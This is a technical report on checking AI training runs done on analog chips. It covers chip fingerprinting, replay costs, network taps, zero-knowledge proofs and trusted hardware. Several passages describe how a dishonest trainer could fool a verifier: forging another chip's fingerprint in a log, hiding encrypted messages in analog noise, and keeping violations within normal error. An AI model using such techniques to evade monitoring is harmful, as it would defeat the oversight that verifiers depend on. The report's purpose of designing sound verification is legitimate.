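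The verifier calculates what a perfect chip of the same design would output for each recorded input, and subtracts this from the recorded output. The residual r_i is the chip's fixed deviation plus fresh noise. For each enrolled chip, the verifier also calculates the deviation d_i that this chip should have added. It then picks the chip with the smallest sum of (r_i - d_i)².

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let ρ · σ be the typical size of a fixed deviation. If the deviations of different chips are unrelated, the patterns of two chips over n outputs are a distance of about ρ · σ · √(2n) apart. The verifier confuses them only if the noise moves the log more than half of this distance towards the wrong pattern. With N enrolled chips, the probability of picking a wrong one is therefore at most

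(N - 1) · Q(ρ · √(n/2))

where Q(x) is the chance that a value from a bell curve lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. For 100,000 chips and an error probability of one in a million, n has to be about 90/ρ².

| Typical fixed deviation | Outputs needed | Reads of a 512-output array |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 σ | 1,000 | 2 |
| 0.1 σ | 9,000 | 18 |
| 0.03 σ | 100,000 | 200 |
| 0.01 σ | 900,000 | 1,800 |

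The number of outputs the verifier needs grows slowly with the number of chips. It needs 45/ρ² outputs to distinguish between two chips and 99/ρ² to find one among a million. A forward pass reads each array once per token, so 18 tokens would be enough at 0.1 σ.

If the trainer names the chip, the verifier can test that claim alone, which also works when the true chip was never enrolled. It calculates

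p = Σ r_i · d_i / Σ d_i²

As with the projection test for weight updates, p is about 1 if the claim is true and about 0 if the log came from an unrelated chip. Distinguishing the two cases at the error rates used for the noise tests takes about 50/ρ² outputs.

Enrolment takes much more data than the later test. The calibration estimate for the noise simulator implies that measuring all the weight errors of a 512-input array to within 0.1 σ per output takes about 51,000 random inputs. If the true deviation is also 0.1 σ, the enrolled pattern is half measurement error, and the test needs twice as many outputs. A verifier who calibrates a model of each chip for the noise test already has these measurements.

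Chips of the same design also differ less than the derivation assumes. Arnal Martínez and colleagues measured the built-in phase of each interferometer in both processors. Matching interferometers differed by 0.53 radians on average, whereas unrelated phases would differ by 1.57. The verifier should subtract the pattern shared by all chips of a design and use only what remains. If the chips' deviations still have a correlation of 0.5, the verifier needs twice as many outputs to tell two chips apart.

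### When the trainer rewrites the weights

In the earlier phase-change example, the programming error shifts a typical output by 3.6 converter steps, so an array that keeps its weights for a month would be easy to recognise. During training, however, the trainer may rewrite the weights after every batch, which would make an enrolled pattern of programming errors useless within seconds.

The verifier has to rely on deviations outside the stored weights, such as converter offsets. The programming error now acts as noise that hides them. Suppose each converter has an offset of 0.1 steps and, in the worst case, all reads after one write share the same programming error. Each write then counts as a single reading with noise of about 3.7 steps, and identifying one array among 100,000 takes about 250 writes. If a chip has 64 such arrays and the verifier combines their outputs, four writes are enough.

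Chip designers have found several physical variations that still identify a chip after its memory is rewritten. The chip in *Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI* draws its analog key from the transistors in the array instead of the memory cells. Park, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, used commercial flash memory, in which the cells form vertical strings. The depth of the doping (added impurities) differs from string to string and determines whether a weak erase pulse clears a cell. The chip can overwrite the resulting pattern and restore it with another weak pulse. The patterns had a uniqueness of 48.7%.

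To identify chips, Garrard and colleagues used resistive cells that had never received the first strong voltage pulse that makes them programmable. These cells are very stable and never hold weights, and the researchers suggest placing them in an unused part of a neural-network chip. But because the cells are separate from those used for computation, they leave no trace in the converter outputs. They can show that the chip is present, but not that the log came from it.

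### Ageing and calibration

A fingerprint changes as the chip ages. Repeatedly overwriting the flash memory slowly raised the conductance of its cells, probably because defects built up in the insulating layer. Park and colleagues simulated a network that used the measured pattern as one layer of fixed weights. Its accuracy remained stable for 10,000 cycles when each weight depended on one cell, but fell sharply when each weight was the difference between two cells, because the cells changed by different amounts. Even the small ResNet-20 run had far more than 10,000 steps.

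As a chip ages, the test of a named chip needs more outputs. If the chip's present deviations have a correlation of c with the enrolled ones, the verifier needs 1/c² times as many outputs, or four times as many at c = 0.5. The verifier can also enrol the chip again at intervals, but each new enrolment must match the previous one before the verifier accepts it, since the trainer could otherwise swap the chip between the two.

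Published reliability values give little evidence of how stable a chip's responses will be over the months that a large training run may take. *Quantum-Secure Physical Unclonable Function enabled by Silicon Photonics Integrated Circuits* (2026), for instance, collected its repeated responses within 30 minutes. It attributes their variation mainly to changes in the light's polarization where the optical fibre meets the chip. Reconnecting the fibre could therefore change the response even if the chip itself has not changed.

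Calibration weakens the fingerprint, because a trainer who wants accurate results will measure the deviations and cancel them. When Arnal Martínez and colleagues adjusted the phases of one processor to match those of the other, the distance between the two chips' responses fell from 44.5% to 29.1%, which was still about ten times the distance between repeated responses from one chip. They attribute the remaining two-thirds of the difference to unequal beam splitters, optical losses and light detectors.

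If calibration shrinks the deviations in a log to a third of their size, the verifier needs nine times as many outputs. The trainer's correction settings also describe the chip's deviations, but they are digital data that anyone can copy, so they are weak evidence of where a computation ran.

### Copying a fingerprint into a log

An attacker can learn to predict the responses of some PUF designs better than others. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) finds that studies evaluate resistance to such prediction inconsistently.

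The problem is more basic for a training log, because the trainer owns the chip and can measure its deviations as thoroughly as the verifier did. A log is only a list of numbers, so the trainer can imitate a chip without physically copying it. Suppose the trainer runs a step on an undeclared chip B and wants the log to point to chip A. If the deviations are constant offsets, the trainer can subtract B's offset from each output and add A's, which takes almost no computation. The trainer must also use the changed outputs in the later digital steps, or the replay will fail.

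Deviations that depend on the input take more computation to forge than offsets do. If chip A's weights are wrong by a matrix E, a trainer forging chip A's deviations has to add E · x for every input x, which takes a digital multiplication as large as the one the array performed. The trainer would have to do this for the whole run, because it commits to its log before the verifier draws any steps. This would remove most of the advantage of using an analog chip, unless a rough approximation of E is enough to pass the test. A verifier should therefore give more weight to input-dependent deviations than to offsets.

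The verifier can also send the chip a new challenge and demand a response within a short time. Park and Kim's authentication protocol includes a fresh random number in each session, which let it reject a replayed response in a simulation. A prompt response is good evidence that chip A is connected and working at that moment, but it doesn't show that chip A produced last week's log.

### Which chip, but not which computation

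Sometimes the trained weights depend on the chip. In a simulation based on measured flash cells, Park and colleagues trained a network to classify heartbeats, with one chip's pattern as a fixed layer. The network was about 80% accurate with that pattern and about 20% accurate with another chip's, which is what random guessing among five equally common classes would give. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy fell much less when the fixed layer was further from the input. A large drop in accuracy on other chips is evidence that the trainer fitted the weights to a particular chip, but the trainer could have done this on a digital computer with a model of that chip.

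Even a genuine fingerprint doesn't reveal what the chip computed. If a trainer lists permitted photographs in place of the forbidden ones it used, as in the earlier example, the later layers' outputs still contain the declared chip's deviations.

A regulator may still want to know which chips took part. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses ways to verify how many accelerators a cluster connects and where they are, for example to enforce export controls. If the verifier has enrolled every declared analog chip, a log that matches none of them suggests undeclared hardware. If two logs for the same hour match the same chip, that chip can't have done all the work recorded in both.

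## Which machine the verifier can use

Even when a log carries the right chip's fingerprint, the verifier still needs a machine to check the computation. It can use the trainer's own chip, another chip of the same type, a digital simulator, or a combination of two machines.

The table compares the single machines for one multiplication on the running example's array. The figures are based on the earlier illustrative values of 1.04 converter steps of fresh noise and rounding per reading and 3.6 steps of programming error. They also assume that a digital chip uses 100 times as much energy as an analog one for the same work.

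| Machine | Typical difference from an honest record | What the verifier has to trust | Energy to repeat 1% of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer's own chip, weights still in place | 1.5 steps | The trainer, who controls the chip | 1% of the run's energy |
| Trainer's own chip, weights written again | 5.3 | The trainer, who controls the chip | 1% |
| Another chip of the same type | 5.3 | The manufacturer | 1% |
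| Simulator of the chip's design | 3.7 | Its own computer and the design data | 100% |
| Simulator calibrated to the trainer's chip | 1.0 | Its own computer and the calibration | 100% |

The trainer's own chip is hardly better than another chip at reproducing the original training run. By the time of the check, training has usually overwritten the weights on the chip, and writing the checkpoint back introduces new programming errors. The trainer could also tamper with the rerun.

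The verifier can use another chip of the same type that the trainer doesn't control, but then the trainer has to reveal its weights and data to whoever operates that chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Shavit's solution, a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

A calibrated simulator matches the training record most closely because it adds no noise of its own. The verifier can run the simulator on any computer it trusts, but needs access to the trainer's chip to calibrate it and must supply the compute for the digital arithmetic.

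### What digital replay costs

If digital hardware needs A times as much energy as analog hardware, and the verifier repeats a share q of the run digitally, the replay uses q · A times the energy of the original run. With A = 100 and q = 1%, the replay uses as much energy as the original analog run. Training and checking together would then use 2% of the energy of an all-digital run, so the trainer would still keep most of the energy saved by using analog hardware.

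The verifier also rarely needs to repeat 1% of a large run, because the number of segments k that it has to draw doesn't grow with the length of the run. For segments of L steps in a run of T steps, the repeated share is

q = k · L / T

The next table gives the energy of a digital replay as a share of the analog run's energy, again with A = 100. The long run is the earlier example with 70 billion weights and 3.75 million steps, and the short run has as many steps as the ResNet-20 run.

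| Sample | 3.75 million steps | 78,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 segments of 50 steps | 4% | 190% |
| 30 single steps | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| 300 segments of 50 steps | 40% | 1,900% |
| 300 single steps | 0.8% | 38% |

With 30 draws, the verifier usually catches a run in which a tenth of the work is fabricated, and 300 are enough for a hundredth. Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for each draw without lowering the chance of catching fabrication, but the trainer then has to keep a checkpoint for every step until the verifier has made its draw. In the 70-billion-weight example, with one draw per minute, the trainer has to store about 29 checkpoints of 840 gigabytes each, or 24 terabytes in total.

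For large runs, the energy needed for digital replay is probably not the main obstacle. About 2,000 digital accelerators could do the whole 70-billion-weight run in 90 days, so in the same time 20 of them could repeat 1% of it, and one could repeat 30 segments of 50 steps. If the trainer has recorded the converter outputs, the random-vector check can reduce the computation further. A detailed simulator would need more computation because it also has to calculate effects such as voltage loss.

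Because the number of draws is fixed, digital replay uses a lot of energy relative to training when the run is small. Checking 30 segments of 50 steps each in the 78,000-step run would take almost twice as much energy as training did.

### Taps, hashes and later challenges

Any of these machines needs trustworthy records. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a way to collect them from existing data centers. The paper assumes that the trainer and the verifier are rival states with very capable hackers, but that neither wants to be caught breaking the agreement.

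The system works as follows.

1. Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable, hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. Only the hashes leave the data center.
2. The trainer stores the original traffic and a list of what it contained. It also recomputes the hashes to confirm that the taps send out nothing else.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The trainer enters the matching data into a sealed evaluation environment inside its own data center.
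4. At least three computers in this environment check the data against the hashes, re-execute the work and test whether it followed the rules. The trainer trusts one of the computers, the verifier another and a third party the last.
5. The computers compare their verdicts and release only a short result in a format that both sides have agreed on.

If the trainer can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the re-execution gives a different result, or if the computers' results differ from each other, the two sides investigate.

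*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes taps that don't require either side to trust the other's chips. The key part is an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together. It copies a light signal without any electronics, so each side can watch everything the other side's device sends. The team has simulated the design in software but not built it, according to Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

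The working paper's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center. Taps on the much faster links inside it would cost about 0.2–1.5%, even if they recorded only random samples. Monitoring training requires either these internal taps or a boundary around the entire cluster, because the chips constantly exchange gradients.

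### What carries over to analog chips

None of the sources on network taps covers analog accelerators, so the following is an inference from how the system works. Analog accelerators would still exchange data over digital networks, so the taps, hashes and random challenges would work without changes.

The taps would also help with a problem that recorded converter outputs do not solve. In the earlier example, a trainer used forbidden photographs but listed permitted ones. If the forbidden photographs entered the cluster through a tap, their hashes are in the verifier's log, and the trainer has to explain that traffic if the verifier picks it. The trainer could still try to hide the photographs inside permitted files. Cankaya acknowledges that the proposed device does not reliably block hidden messages entering the cluster, only those leaving it.

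Re-execution is the part of the scheme that assumes digital reproducibility. Cankaya expects an exact match once the trainer has logged its setup, but logging the setup does not make an analog array's results repeat exactly. The evaluation environment would have to replay the digital steps from recorded converter outputs and test those outputs against a noise model. The three computers could still reach identical verdicts, because the recorded outputs already include the noise and each computer can run the same reproducible program on them. If they repeated the work on analog chips instead, they would sometimes disagree about a borderline result even when everyone was honest.

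Analog noise also lets a trainer hide messages in the outputs. With exact replay, the verifier can confirm that every outgoing number follows from the inputs. But a converter output with one step of noise contains about 2.1 unpredictable bits, and a trainer could replace them with an encrypted message that has the same distribution as the noise. One reading of 512 outputs could carry more than 1,000 hidden bits. These messages matter only if the outputs, or numbers that preserve their noise, leave the monitored area.

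The working paper's optional memory checks would only partly work on analog hardware. In these checks, the verifier requests a random piece of the data a machine supposedly holds and times the response. Digital memory returns the exact bits, but an analog array that holds the only copy of a weight returns a slightly different reading each time.

### A trusted machine and an untrusted one

GPU work is easiest to replay exactly on the same type of hardware the trainer used, which the verifier may not trust. Cankaya proposes using two replay devices. One is a copy of the trainer's system, which is precise but untrusted. The other is the verifier's own device, which the verifier trusts but which reproduces the results only approximately.

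The untrusted device receives the claimed inputs but never the claimed outputs, so a compromised device can't simply return the expected answer and has to do the computation to produce a match. In the version Cankaya describes in Part III, the trusted device controls the untrusted one and makes rough checks of its own. The trainer uses optical splitters to watch what the trusted device sends to the verifier.

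The rough checks are necessary because hiding the answer doesn't prevent every kind of collusion. If the trainer's chips and the copy both contain the same hidden circuit, which changes the result for certain inputs, they would produce the same wrong answer for those inputs. The trusted device would detect the change if it were larger than the device's own imprecision.

With analog chips, the two machines would largely swap roles (again a derivation). The copy is no longer precise. In the example, its readings typically differ from the trainer's by 5.3 steps, while those of the trusted digital simulator differ by only 1.0 once the verifier has calibrated it. The copy's remaining advantage is its low energy use. It could repeat 1% of the run using 1% of the run's energy, while the simulator checked 1% of the copy's multiplications using another 1%. Together they would use 2% of the run's energy,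 instead of the 100% needed to simulate the whole sample, but most of the sample would get only the weaker comparison between two noisy chips.

### Proving the arithmetic without showing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer can convince the verifier that a computation was correct without revealing private inputs such as its weights. The verifier then needs no replay machine. Such proofs have so far been expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites an earlier estimate that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Older systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed, because they replace floating-point arithmetic with a form of exact arithmetic.

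The 2026 proposal deals with both problems. Before training, the trainer commits to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. At every step, it also commits to six sets of intermediate values per layer. When the auditor selects a step, the trainer runs that step again on a GPU, and the proof program checks that the values match the commitments and that randomly chosen entries follow from their inputs under the rounding rules of the BF16 and FP32 number formats. To check the arithmetic, the program splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, and uses about 90 simple equations for each multiplication or addition.

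Checking 4,605 random entries of a matrix product misses an error that affects 1% of the entries with a probability of only

0.99^4605 ≈ 10^-20

Network taps serve as an independent witness, since a trainer could otherwise commit to a consistent record of work that never took place.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, but nobody has measured the total. The largest part is the 1.6–8.2% for making the GPUs deterministic, a figure that comes from tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. Some ways of dividing a model among GPUs would currently add far more, because deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64–89%.

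They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a network with at least a million weights. If that is infeasible, the protocol would need a new design. The protocol also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their weights for each token, although both are common among leading models.

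The proposal depends on exact arithmetic even more than ordinary replay does. If an analog trainer reran the selected step, the result would not match its earlier commitments, and the proof program would have no rounding rule to check.

A different statement might be provable. The array's digital inputs and the converter outputs are whole numbers, so a proof could show that the differences between recorded and predicted outputs have the right average and variance. That calculation needs no floating-point arithmetic, and the older proof systems might handle it well. But the proof would inherit every weakness of the noise test, including its dependence on honest calibration. (This is a suggestion derived from the two methods, and no published system appears to do it.)

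### Checks that don't repeat the work

With attested hardware, the verifier trusts a chip instead of re-executing the training. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can sign a statement about which program it ran. NVIDIA's H100 has one, with secret keys that the manufacturer builds into each chip.

This approach assumes almost nothing about arithmetic, because the signature covers the program and its data and doesn't require the result to be repeatable. In principle, that makes it a good fit for analog chips. A protected circuit beside the converters could sign each output before the trainer had a chance to edit it, which would prevent the forged fingerprints described earlier. However, the protection would have to enclose the array as well. Heating the array or changing its supply voltage would alter the results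 without changing any signed software. (These points about analog chips are derived.)

Experience with digital chips gives reason for caution. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an earlier protected environment, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that protected environments on GPUs did not yet cover work spread across several GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few companies control the designs, and they estimate that chips made specially for verification would take six to ten years to deploy. Cankaya advises researchers against spending much effort on chips that two rival states could both trust. Attackers can hide a malicious change in how a chip is manufactured, without adding any components to its layout.

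Cruder checks don't require the verifier to repeat the arithmetic or use trusted chips. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* discusses limits on the amount and speed of data exchange between chips, which a verifier can monitor without reading the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines several technical methods with whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. It also suggests using power meters to estimate how much computation a data center performs. That estimate would need a correction for analog hardware. If the verifier assumed ordinary GPUs, chips that were 100 times as efficient could do 100 times as much work as the verifier estimated.

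### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. It places proof-of-learning and proof of training in the "requires R&D" category, which it defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation built on existing commercial chips | Near-term |
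| Remote attestation that withstands a determined state | Requires R&D |
| Trusted execution environments for verifying AI workloads | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D |
| Approval of each training run by several parties' cryptographic keys | Speculative |

The rating for proof of training looks slightly too low for small digital runs, because ReplayAudit has already replayed fine-tuning steps exactly. It seems fair for a full-scale run by an uncooperative state. The taxonomy does not rate analog training separately, but with no prototype or published scheme, it would rank no higher than the third category and arguably belongs in the fourth.

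### The burden on honest trainers

Verification burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power among those who run it. They propose limiting it to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, analyzing data confidentially and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

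The size limit removes much of the objection for today's analog hardware, because it would exempt both the small inference chips and the laboratory training experiments. Verification would be more burdensome for a large analog training machine than for a digital one, since the analog machine would also have to record converter outputs and pause training for calibration.

Honest trainers also face false alarms. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads per day. A million tests per day with a false alarm rate of one in a million would give a 63% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day. A reader of Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the forum version of the working paper, points out that a cheater could keep its violations within the range of normal errors while the verifier learned from false alarms to dismiss anomalies. The comment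 was about AI agents that judge whether work follows the rules, but it applies at least as well to noisy chips.

Cankaya wants the two sides to measure typical false alarms in advance and agree on how to investigate them. Repeating a noise test on the same record would not help, because the noise in the record would be the same and so would the verdict. The verifier would have to test other steps from the same period. Those tests can confirm a violation that the trainer repeated, but they can't resolve suspicion about a single step.
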